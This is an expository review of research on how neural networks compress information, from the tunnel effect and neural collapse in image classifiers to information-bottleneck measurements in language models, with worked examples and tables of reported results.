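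Abel also studied agents that face a series of related tasks. In one version of the maze, the goal could be in any of three rooms, and every square had a colour that the agent could change but that affected nothing else. Abstractions based on a sample of the tasks sped up learning. In a larger maze without colours, they made almost no difference, because few states were interchangeable and about 150 of the 200 remained distinct. Treating each room as a single state, which seems sensible to a person, ruined learning in that maze because the agent could not tell where it was within a room and so could not find the door.

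When the goal could be in any of the four corners, Abel computed an abstraction for each goal and merged two squares only if all four abstractions merged them. Under this rule, adding a goal can split groups of squares but never join them, so an agent that has to serve more goals can discard less information.

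## Compression in deep layers and transfer to new classes

An ordinary image classifier is trained to predict labels, and its designers rarely add an objective for discarding information. Its later layers still compress the input, at least in the sense that they use fewer dimensions and form tighter clusters. When experimenters freeze such a network and reuse it for classes it was not trained on, a middle layer often works better than the last one, which is the strongest evidence that compression can hurt.

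### Probing each layer

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) tracked the compression in three kinds of image classifier by taking two measurements at each layer. For the first, they froze the network and trained a linear probe to predict the label from that layer's activity.

The second measurement, numerical rank, counts the dimensions along which the layer's activity varies appreciably. The singular values of the activity's covariance matrix, computed over many images, give the variance along each main direction. The numerical rank is the number of singular values greater than a thousandth of the largest. If the singular values were 500, 80, 2, 0.3 and 0.01, the cut-off would be 0.5 and the rank would be 3.

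Because the cut-off is relative, rank can fall without loss of information. Suppose a code for the two-bit image has the coordinates 100C and S. Nearly all the variance lies along the first coordinate, so the numerical rank is 1, but a probe with a large enough weight on the second could still read the background perfectly. A lower rank therefore suggests that some features have become harder to read, but not necessarily that they are gone.

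In every network, probe accuracy on the training classes rose through the early layers and then almost levelled off. The table shows the first layer where it reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. CINIC-10 is a larger set of small photographs, also in ten classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | 4 | – | – |
| VGG-19, 19 layers | 7 | 8 | 7 |
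| ResNet-34, 34 layers | 20 | 29 | 17 |

Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. In VGG-19's tunnel, each class's cluster contracted, the clusters moved further apart, and the rank fell to about the number of classes. Making the fully connected network deeper only lengthened its tunnel. A VGG network trained from scratch without the extra layers was about as accurate as the full one.

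To test transfer, the researchers took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted new probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then declined along with the rank. They also trained networks on different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and probed them with CIFAR-10. With fewer training classes, the tunnel was longer and the decline began earlier. Similarly, in Abel's mazes, an agent with more goals could merge fewer states.

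### What collapse removes

Neural collapse is the limit of this contraction. Harun and colleagues describe it by four properties:

1. The codes of all images in a class gather around one point, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their overall centre, have equal lengths and are as far apart as possible.
3. The readout's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's mean.
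4. The readout in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

With three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle, which spans two dimensions. In general, K equidistant means span K − 1 dimensions, which explains why rank falls to roughly the number of classes.

Suppose a network trained on ten classes collapsed every image, including images of new classes, to one of ten codes. A new readout could attach only one label to each code, so on a task with 100 equally common classes, its accuracy could be at most 10%. Real networks don't collapse this completely, and an image of a new class may land between the old clusters. But the calculation shows why a representation that is excellent for the classes it was trained on can be nearly useless for others.

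### Losses that separate classes better

Comparing layers can't fully isolate the effect of compression, because late layers also differ from early ones in other ways. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) compares the same layer across networks trained with nine different losses. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each loss, froze them, and fitted linear probes on eight other data sets.

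Their measure of clustering was class separation,

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total,

where d_within is the average distance between the codes of two images from the same class, and d_total is the average distance between any two codes, with every class weighted equally. Distance here means one minus the cosine of the angle between the codes. Complete collapse gives a separation of 1.

The table shows four of the nine losses. Softmax cross-entropy is the standard classification loss, and cosine softmax is a variant that uses only the angles between codes and readout weights. The last three columns give probe accuracy on kinds of food, car models and pet breeds.

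| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

The standard loss gave the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but the best representations for most of the other data sets. Across the losses, greater class separation went with lower average transfer accuracy (rank correlation −0.93).

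Different losses may change more than separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also ran a comparison in which they varied only the temperature of cosine softmax. The loss divides each cosine by the temperature before turning it into a probability. At a temperature of 0.01, a difference of 0.125 between two cosines has the same effect as a difference of 1 at 0.08. A network trained at a high temperature must therefore align its codes much more closely with their class directions to make confident predictions.

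Raising the temperature from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.634 to 0.770 and accuracy on cars fell from 38.6% to 25.7%. This is better evidence than the comparison of losses, because transfer got much worse while ImageNet accuracy stayed the same. At 0.01, ImageNet accuracy was only 74.9%, but accuracy on cars was 62.9%. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) also found that networks trained with softmax can settle on codes of much lower rank than the number of classes, and that tuning the temperature can either compress the codes or improve performance on out-of-distribution data.

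Compression harms transfer mostly when the learned representation is kept frozen. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on each new data set, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine loss functions. The choice of loss function had consistently affected only about the last third of the network, and fine-tuning changes those layers substantially.

### Which networks have a tunnel

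The tunnel experiments used images of only 32 by 32 pixels and at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect extends to other conditions. They trained 64 networks, most of them on 100 ImageNet classes, and fitted 8,604 linear probes to their layers. For each new data set, they computed the percentage of accuracy retained,

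100 × (probe accuracy at the last layer before the readout) / (probe accuracy at the best layer).

If the best layer gives 40% accuracy and the last gives 30%, the network retains 75% of its best accuracy. Averaged over the new data sets, retention was below 80% for 39 of the 64 networks and at least 95% for four, which counted as having no real tunnel.

The next table gives average retention in several paired comparisons.

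| Change | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| From 10 to 100 training classes (CIFAR) | 35.8% → 73.4% |
| Adding random crops and flips | 64.3% → 78.4% |
| Removing two early steps that shrink the image | 64.9% → 84.4% |
| From an 11-layer to a 17-layer VGG network | 89.2% → 69.4% |
| From the 11-layer VGG network to ResNet-34 | 87.2% → 62.8% |

The last comparison was meant to test the effect of having more parameters per training image, but the two networks also differ in design. The evidence for an effect of the number of classes is stronger. With the total fixed at 10,000 images, dividing them among more classes greatly weakened the tunnel. Adding more images of the same 100 classes made relatively little difference.

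Larger images usually helped too. With crops and flips, the 17-layer VGG network retained 66.0% when trained on 32-pixel images and 89.1% when trained on 224-pixel ones. But in a small vision transformer trained without crops and flips, retention fell from 95.3% to 63.6% with the larger images. Its average transfer accuracy at the last layer was about 32% at both image sizes, so a code can have high retention without being good if the earlier layers were no better.

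Harun and colleagues then examined eight widely used networks that other groups had trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Six retained between 95% and 100% on average. The exceptions were two ResNet-50 networks, one trained with labels (82.0%) and one initially trained without them (86.2%). The original hypothesis was that any sufficiently large network would form a tunnel. In the revised version, the extractor's length depends on the diversity of the training data, and with enough diversity the extractor fills the whole network.

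The averages hide large differences between tasks. At its last layer, the ResNet-50 trained with labels retained 96.7% of its best layer's accuracy on a set of 64 classes chosen because they do not occur in ImageNet. It retained 73.9% on bird species, 65.7% on flowers and 37.3% on aircraft models, where accuracy fell from about 46% at the best layer to 17% at the last. New classes alone therefore caused little loss in this network. The losses were largest on tasks that require fine distinctions within one kind of thing, and such distinctions are of little use for telling aircraft from other objects, which is what the network was trained to do.

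The two groups also disagree about whether the tunnel is specific to its labels. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the extractor and tunnel after each stage. Combining the first extractor with the second tunnel hardly changed accuracy on the first five classes (92.0% before, 92.5% after). This suggests that the tunnel compresses whatever the extractor provides, without selecting features for particular labels. But when Harun and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, the same swap cut accuracy from 64.0% to 37.6%, so the tunnel was partly specific to its classes, at least in that larger task.

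### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Besides improving accuracy on the training classes, collapse can help a system recognise when an image belongs to none of those classes and decline to label it. If the known classes form tight clusters, an unfamiliar image is more likely to fall outside all of them.

Harun and colleagues measured detection and transfer at different layers of a VGG network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The degree of collapse correlated at 0.77 with performance at detecting unfamiliar images and at −0.60 with performance on new classes. Depth could account for part of both correlations, since later layers tend to be more collapsed. Similarly, *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that the final layer was the most reliable single layer for detection and that switching to another layer brought marginal and inconsistent gains at best.

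If one code can't serve both purposes well, a network can use two. Harun and colleagues divided theirs into an encoder, for transfer, and a projector placed after it, for detection. To prevent collapse in the encoder, they added a penalty based on entropy. The entropy of a continuous code falls without limit as its clusters shrink to points, so a network that must keep entropy high can't collapse. They estimated entropy from the distance between each code and its nearest neighbour in the same batch of N images, after scaling all codes to length one:

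penalty = −(1/N) Σ log(distance to nearest neighbour).

Halving every distance between codes raises the penalty by log 2, and the penalty becomes infinite if two codes coincide. By contrast, the researchers encouraged collapse in the projector. They fixed its weights in the symmetrical arrangement that class means form under collapse, and trained only the rest of the network.

The table gives average error, in per cent, on eight other data sets. Transfer error is the error of new linear probes. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the system classifies as familiar at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

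| Network | Code | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-17 | Ordinary network | 49.5 | 94.9 |
| | Encoder | 41.9 | 87.6 |
| | Projector | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary network | 49.4 | 97.4 |
| | Encoder | 47.7 | 86.2 |
| | Projector | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | Ordinary network | 52.7 | 90.2 |
| | Encoder | 52.6 | 90.9 |
| | Projector | 63.5 | 83.2 |

In all three networks, the projector was better at detecting unfamiliar images and the encoder was better at transfer. Detection was still poor, since even the best projector accepted 65% of the unfamiliar images.

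The results are weaker evidence that preventing collapse improves transfer. In ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the encoder transferred about as well as the ordinary network (52.6% against 52.7%), so the 11-point gap between encoder and projector arose because the projector got worse. In VGG-17 the encoder improved by 7.7 points, but Harun and colleagues had also replaced batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activity using statistics from the current batch of images. When they put it back and kept the rest of their method, transfer error rose to 52.0%, higher than in the ordinary network. The entropy penalty therefore can't explain all of the improvement, though the replacement also reduced collapse and may have helped for that reason.

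### The same labels after a shift

These experiments mostly change the labels, so they don't refute the claim that discarding information helps with familiar classes in unfamiliar situations. A representation that merges different models of aircraft will do badly at identifying the model, but may still recognise an aircraft in unusual weather.

Some of the same networks transfer better when the new classes overlap with the training classes. Masarczyk and colleagues probed networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several other data sets. Accuracy fell least through the tunnel on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, slightly greater separation consistently helped on only one data set, pets, and 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Greater separation also helped when they fitted a new readout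 for the original ImageNet classes with only 40 images per class. They describe such representations as "overfit" to the training classes, not to the training images.

Kornblith and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of the two kinds of generalisation, because they also tested their networks on shifted images of ImageNet classes. Accuracy on these images varied much less between losses than accuracy on new classes did. The loss that separated classes most could lower a network's accuracy on cars by 45 points, but no drop of that size occurred when the labels stayed the same. This result shows only that separation does far less damage under shifts, not that it protects a network against them. Lee and colleagues' compression penalty improved both kinds of generalisation in the same networks, but those networks kept much more information than a class label requires.

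Other evidence suggests that late layers can be a poor choice even for the original labels. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, froze existing networks and fitted a linear probe to each layer, using only data from the original training distribution. They used some shifted images to choose the best layer and tested on others. The table compares accuracy on the worst group for that layer and for the last layer before the readout. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with sex, and MultiCelebA is a version with several such correlations.

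| Test | Last layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

Choosing among several layers gives the earlier ones an advantage, but that doesn't fully explain their gains. On Waterbirds, the second-to-last layer scored 86.7% on its own. The gains were much smaller for ImageNet classes in other styles, at about 2 points for silhouettes and for images whose texture and shape conflict, and less than 1 point for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

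Uselis and Oh also fitted the probes on data from the shifted distribution, which helps to explain the difference. On Waterbirds, the last layer then scored 93.9% and the one before it 94.0%. The last layer had therefore kept the information about the bird, but a probe trained on the skewed images was less effective at using it. The layer had compressed its input without removing the misleading information. On coloured digits, an earlier layer of a ResNet still scored 16.8 points higher than the last layer with probes fitted on shifted data, so the last layer had probably made the digit itself harder to recover.

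Uselis and Oh also compared distances between images within each group, such as blond men in CelebA. For rare groups, the last layer placed test images unusually far from training images of the same group, while earlier layers mostly kept them together. Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layers may have memorised the few rare training examples. If so, the tight clusters seen in training would partly resemble the memorising encoder described earlier, which gives every training photograph the right code but is unreliable on new ones.

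## How much information trained networks keep, from small classifiers to language models

A layer can have low rank and tight clusters without losing information about its input, so researchers have to count bits to find out whether training makes networks discard information. They have tried to do this since 2017, first in classifiers with a few dozen units and recently in language models with billions of parameters. Much of the debate has been about what the bit counts measure.

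### Two phases of training

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) described each layer by two numbers, its mutual information with the input, I(X;Z), and with the label, I(Z;Y). Plotting one against the other gives the information plane, and each layer traces a path across it during training.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's main task was artificial. Each input was 12 bits long, giving 4,096 equally likely inputs, and a rule assigned each input one of two labels with very little randomness. The rule had a symmetry that sorted the inputs into 64 groups, so a code that kept only the group, which takes at most 6 bits, would have been enough to predict the label as well as the full input does. The network's layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. The hidden units applied tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To calculate information,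 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's activity fell into.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, and all followed similar paths. The layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input for thousands more. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed this compression was largely why deep networks don't overfit.

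They attributed the compression to randomness in training. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, computes each weight update from a small random batch of examples. Once a network fits its data, these updates are mostly random and the weights drift. They argued that this drift erases information that isn't needed to predict the labels.

They also found that in networks trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed a good deal of information about the label, which they likened to overfitting. In networks trained on 85%, information about the label mostly rose. So even on their account, compression helps only if the training sample is large enough to show which information is relevant.

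### What the bins measured

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the compression phase with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The compression phase disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits also showed compression with tanh but not with ReLU.

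A single unit is enough to explain the difference. Suppose the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 are equally likely, and the unit multiplies its input by a weight before applying tanh or ReLU. Weights usually start small and grow during training. The table gives the information measured by sorting the unit's activity into bins. Tanh has 30 bins, and ReLU has 100 between zero and the largest activity, as in Saxe and colleagues' version.

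| Weight | Bits registered, tanh | Bits registered, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

With tanh, the binned count rises and then falls as the weight grows. At a weight of 0.01, all four outputs are close to zero and fall into the two middle bins. At a weight of 3, they are so close to −1 or 1 that they fall into the two end bins. The rise and fall come from the bins, which are not part of the network. The four outputs are different numbers at every weight, so the unit always carries 2 bits and a later layer could still separate all four inputs. The ReLU unit loses half a bit at every weight, because it outputs zero for both negative inputs.

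Measuring information by adding noise to the activity, instead of using bins, has a similar drawback. Two networks that make identical predictions can get different measurements. Multiplying a hidden unit's activity by 10 and dividing its readout weight by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged. But with measurement noise of variance 1, a Gaussian activity of variance 1 carries ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits before the scaling and ½ log₂ 101 ≈ 3.3 bits after it.

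Saxe and colleagues found no consistent link between compression and generalisation either. ReLU and linear networks could generalise well without compressing. One linear network overfitted badly without compressing, and tanh networks trained on 30% of the data overfitted while compressing. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every training step used the whole data set, so compression did not require randomness in training.

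One of their experiments supports a weaker form of the original idea. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, only 30 of which affected the target. The hidden layer's information about the other 70 rose at first and then fell, while its total information about the input, I(X;Z), kept rising because the network was learning more about the relevant 30. The case for discarding information requires only that a network discard misleading details, and this experiment shows that it can do so without reducing I(X;Z).

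### Noise inside the network

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the true I(X;Z) cannot change during training in a tanh network without noise. If the inputs come from a finite set, almost any choice of weights gives each input a different code. In the task with 4,096 inputs, every layer therefore holds 12 bits throughout training, even a layer of two units. For continuous inputs, the information is infinite. When they made the bins narrower, the measured curves flattened towards 12 bits. They concluded that the earlier experiments had measured clustering, because codes that gather in fewer places occupy fewer bins.

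To study a measure of information that can change, researchers built noise into the network itself by adding a random Gaussian number to the output of every hidden unit. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, stresses that noise or bins were only part of the measurement in earlier work. A little noise had little effect on accuracy in a network that classified handwritten digits. It made about 50 errors on its validation images without noise and about 51 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1.

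The measurement still takes a lot of computation. For one small network, the theorem required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of about 10% of the plotted range. The researchers used 4 million after checking that larger samples did not change the result.

In a noisy network, clustering removes information. One example is a single tanh unit with four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, where only the last has a different label. As the weight grows, the outputs for the first three inputs approach −1 in turn, until the noise hides the differences between them. If the inputs are equally likely, the output carries nearly 2 bits about the input while all four outputs are distinct, and about 0.81 bits after the three have merged. With much stronger noise, the first three outputs are never distinguishable, so the information only rises as the two classes move apart. Whether training compresses the representation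 therefore depends on the noise level as well as on what the network learns.

Goldfeld and colleagues also trained a noisy version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network. The compression phase reappeared, but the loss on test data began to rise after about 3,200 passes, while two of the deeper layers were still compressing. They then added a constraint that keeps the weight matrices close to orthogonal, which prevented most units from saturating. Compression almost vanished, the test loss no longer rose, and accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. These results come from one small task, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that compression causes good generalisation.

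They disagreed with Saxe and colleagues on one point, finding that a linear network could compress, and so could a network with leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative numbers instead of removing them. Clustering can therefore arise without saturation.

In larger networks, binning can fail in the opposite direction. When Goldfeld and colleagues divided each unit's range into just two bins in a digit classifier, almost every one of 10,000 images still had its own pattern of bins. The information estimate therefore stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits throughout training, although the distances between the images' codes showed that the classes were clustering.

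### Why two studies found opposite relationships

Adilova and colleagues compared about 500 trained networks, using two other kinds of noise. In some networks, the encoder learned how much Gaussian noise to add to each code, as in Fischer's conditional bottleneck. In the rest, Gaussian dropout multiplied each activity by a random number with a mean of 1 and a fixed variance. An earlier proof had shown that Gaussian dropout keeps I(X;Z) finite in ReLU networks, and Adilova and colleagues extended it to smooth activation functions such as tanh.

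Their toy model explains why tighter clusters usually went with more information in these networks but with less in Goldfeld and colleagues'. For a code with two coordinates, the information about the input beyond what the label provides is

I(X;Z|Y) = log₂(1 + s/n),

where s is the variance of the encoder's output within a class and n is the variance of the noise. The total variance within a cluster is s + n.

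| Encoder variance s | Noise variance n | Variance within a cluster | Bits beyond the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 3.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 3.46 |

In Goldfeld and colleagues' networks, the noise was fixed and training pulled the codes together, so clusters got tighter and information fell, as in the move from the first row to the second. In a conditional bottleneck, stronger compression adds noise, so information also falls but the clusters get looser, as in the move from the first row to the third. The last row has the tightest clusters, but its code keeps as much information as the first row's.

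On training data, the rank correlation between information and the looseness of clusters was −0.75 for the bottleneck networks and −0.46 for those with dropout. The correlation was unstable across three groups of dropout networks, at −0.54 in the group that underfitted, 0.27 in the one that fitted normally and 0.37 in the one that overfitted.

Among the bottleneck networks, those that kept more information tended to be more accurate on test data, with a correlation of 0.74. But the experimenters had increased the compression strength until networks underfitted, so this mostly confirms that too much compression reduces accuracy. Among the dropout networks, accuracy on the training data had little relation to either measure.

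### An accurate network that can be run backwards

If a classifier had to discard information gradually to perform well, one that kept everything until its last step should do badly. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built such a network. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

(a, b) → (b, a + F(b)).

F can be any function, including one that loses information. Suppose F squares its input, a is 3 and b is 5. The block outputs b, which is 5, and a + F(b), which is 3 + 25 = 28. To reverse the step, we read off b = 5, compute F(5) = 25 and subtract it from 28 to recover a = 3. Squaring alone gives the same result for 5 and −5, but the block also passes b on unchanged. Ordinary networks shrink an image by pooling neighbouring values, which can't be undone. Jacobsen and colleagues instead rearranged the values into more channels.

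The table gives the percentage error on ImageNet. In both reversible versions, one can recover the image exactly from any layer before the last step, which averages over positions in the image and computes a score for each class. The larger version pads the input with zeros, so its layers hold more numbers than the image does.

| Network | Error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.7 | 26 million |
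| RevNet, partly reversible | 25.2 | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, larger version | 24.7 | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, smaller version | 26.7 | 29 million |

The larger version matched the ordinary network but had about seven times as many parameters. A reversible network similar in size to the ordinary one did 2 points worse. Jacobsen and colleagues suspect better tuning would narrow this gap, since they tried few settings.

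The layers of the reversible network still drew images of the same class together and separated the classes. Its inverse was also very sensitive to small changes in many directions, so a little noise in the code could produce large errors in the reconstructed image. The network had shrunk many differences between images without removing them. This refutes the claim that a network has to lose information in its hidden layers to generalise well to new samples. Jacobsen and colleagues did not test the network under distribution shift, where the shrunken differences might still cause errors in a readout that had learned to amplify them.

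### Language models as lossless codes

Language models also keep their whole input, without any special design. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector for every token from that token and the ones before it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that different texts almost surely lead to different vectors. In billions of comparisons across six models, no two texts had the same vector, and the paper's algorithm recovered the exact text from a model's vectors.

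The proof treats the vector at the last token as a function of the model's weights. For two different texts, the difference between their vectors is a smooth function of the weights that is either zero everywhere or zero only for a vanishingly small set of them. Random starting weights therefore almost surely give the two texts different vectors, and the proof shows that training preserves this. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the model's next-token probabilities. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that recovery always has a single correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

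For text within a model's context window, I(X;Z) equals the entropy of the text, both before and after training. Such a model can therefore be called a lossy compression of its input only under a coarser measure.

### How Conklin and colleagues measure compression

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, the conference paper that Conklin's essay accompanies, describe the training of language models as lossy compression. Earlier methods of binning would need far too much memory for models of this size, so they used a softer version:

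1. Scale every vector in a layer to length one, which leaves only its direction.
2. Pick 100 random directions as reference points.
3. Assign each vector partly to every reference point, with larger shares for the points closest to it in direction.
4. Average these shares over all the vectors, compute the entropy of the result, and divide by its largest possible value. Then average over layers to get H(Z).
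5. Repeat the calculation for the vectors of each token x separately, and subtract:

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z|X = x).

Suppose there were only two reference points and two equally common tokens, with one token's vectors split 60/40 between the points and the other's split 40/60. H(Z) would be 1 bit and H(Z|X) about 0.971 bits, so the estimate would be about 0.029 bits, even if the vectors identified the token perfectly. The method thus measures how strongly the token affects the broad direction of the vectors. Conklin and colleagues claim only that their entropy estimate is useful for comparing models on the same text, not that it recovers the true entropy.

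They call the information about the preceding text "complexity" and the information about the following text "expressivity". Most long contexts occur only once, so they used only the last one to four tokens of the context and the same number of tokens from the following text. Their main estimates used 10,000 samples of web text.

### The path of training

Few developers release intermediate versions of a model, but the developers of OLMo2, a family of open language models, do. In the 7-billion-parameter model, expressivity rose first. When the model's prediction error began to level off, complexity started to fall and the ratio of expressivity to complexity rose. This resembles the two phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported. Conklin and colleagues found the same pattern with two other collections of text and with 50 reference points instead of 100. When they measured three or four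 tokens of context, both expressivity and complexity fell in the second phase.

The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-parameter model completed only the first phase, then oscillated while its ratio slowly got worse. SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, also did not compress the way the larger OLMo2 models had. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity.

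Results from Pythia, an older family of models, make the role of size less clear. The 1.4-billion-parameter version went through both phases, but the 6.9-billion-parameter version was still expanding late in training. Both had trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. Conklin and colleagues therefore suggest that the larger Pythia model was undertrained and that the smaller one had less to compress. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and testing it would require models trained on different amounts of the same data.

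### Compression and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 finished models from six families. They correlated information measured at the token level with average scores on six benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, several kinds of reasoning and instruction following.

| Measure | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
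| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Models that kept less information about the current token did better, and those with a high ratio did better still. Expressivity alone had no clear relation to the scores. The ratio predicted results on every kind of task except following precise instructions (0.07).

Preference information is the information in the vectors about whether people preferred or rejected an answer. The model has kept this information, so its high correlation with benchmark scores does not show that discarding information helps. The preferred answers in the data also tended to be more relevant or more correct, so a model that can recognise a good answer will score high on this measure and probably on the benchmarks too.

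Other results also suggest that better models keep different information, not just less. Conklin and colleagues separated the information about the current token from what the preceding tokens add to it:

I(Z; current, previous) = I(Z; current) + I(Z; previous | current).

The second term, information about context, would reflect whether the vector for "bank" differs after "river" and after "savings". In better models, a smaller share of the information was about the current token and a larger share was about the context. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model had more information about tokens and less about context than the larger OLMo2 models. This fits the bottleneck idea that a code should keep what helps with prediction, but a model's total information is little guide to whether it keeps what helps.

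All of these are correlations across finished models, many of which share a developer and a training recipe. Conklin and colleagues also controlled for the number of parameters, but models differ in other ways, such as the quality of their training data, and better data could improve both a model's scores and its ratio. Testing whether compression itself matters would require changing it while keeping the data and model size the same.

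### Distance from a line

The claim that language models approach optimal compression depends on how "optimal" is defined. The true bottleneck curve gives the maximum information a code can hold about the target for a given amount of information about the input. Conklin and colleagues could compute this curve only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, so they instead used the line I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z), which they acknowledge is generally a looser bound.

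A model's distance from that line does not show how much irrelevant information it has kept, because even a perfect code can be well below the line. Suppose the input is a single fair bit that matches the label 90% of the time. A code that keeps the bit is a minimal sufficient representation, yet it has 1 bit about the input and only 0.531 bits about the label, a ratio of 0.53. No code could remove this shortfall, because it comes from the unpredictability of the label.

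The inequality behind the line, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), requires that Z depend only on X. This condition fails when X is only the last few tokens, because a language model computes its vectors from the whole preceding text. The vectors could therefore carry more information about the next token than about X. The ratio is still useful for comparing models on the same text, but a value near 1 does not prove that the compression is optimal.

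### Evidence on unfamiliar text

The six benchmarks test difficult skills, but their designers did not build them to differ from the training data in a known way. The training data may include similar questions. A high score therefore doesn't measure how well a model performs under distribution shift, and we can't tell from the correlations whether compression improves that performance.

Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), includes a more direct test with much smaller models. Its out-of-distribution examples placed familiar tokens in new contexts. The models reached their best performance on ordinary test data early in training, but began to succeed on the new contexts only about 10,000 steps later, during a long phase in which their representations slowly compressed. This timing is consistent with compression helping, but some other slow change in the network could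 also explain it. New combinations of familiar parts are also only one kind of shift, as the two-bit image illustrates.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured how many dimensions a model's representations spread across, instead of measuring bits. It followed OLMo and Pythia models through training and found three phases. In one, the representations spread into many more dimensions just as the models' memorisation of short word sequences peaked.

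They also examined training after the initial phase. Developers often continue to train a model on example answers, or on pairs of answers labelled with the one people preferred. Both methods expanded the representations and improved performance on data like the new training data, but made the models less robust on other data. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers compressed the representations instead. It made the models' output match what the reward measured more closely, but also made it less varied.

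Among these studies' findings on language models, the link between expansion and poor robustness comes closest to supporting the claim that discarding information helps generalisation. But training on a narrow set of answers could cause both the expansion and the poor robustness, without the number of dimensions affecting robustness. A better test would train copies of one model on the same answers, limit the number of dimensions in some of them, and compare the copies on unfamiliar text.

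## Compression and transfer in people and animals

Experimenters can't fix the number of dimensions in a person's representation as they can in a network's, so psychologists control what people learn first. They then use later mistakes and response times to infer which information people have stopped paying attention to. Neuroscientists can record brain activity directly, but often only after an animal has mastered the task.

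### Learning to ignore a feature

In an extra-dimensional shift task, people first learn to sort objects by one feature, such as colour, and then have to sort them by a previously irrelevant one, such as shape. Whitefield and Summerfield (2025), in *The Effect of Representational Compression on Flexibility Across Learning*, used such a task and varied the length of the first stage to control how compressed the representation became. A longer first stage made both people and neural networks less flexible. In the networks, greater compression meant that more of the representation had to change after the shift. Adding a reconstruction objective kept more dimensions in use and reduced the loss of flexibility, presumably because a network that has to reconstruct the whole object must retain its shape even while learning about its colour.

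The hypothesis in a workshop abstract of the study was that compression reduces flexibility but improves generalisation. The reported results include a loss of flexibility but no gain in generalisation, and the hypothesis in the conference abstract covers only the loss. The evidence about people is also indirect, because longer pretraining could strengthen a habit without compressing anything.

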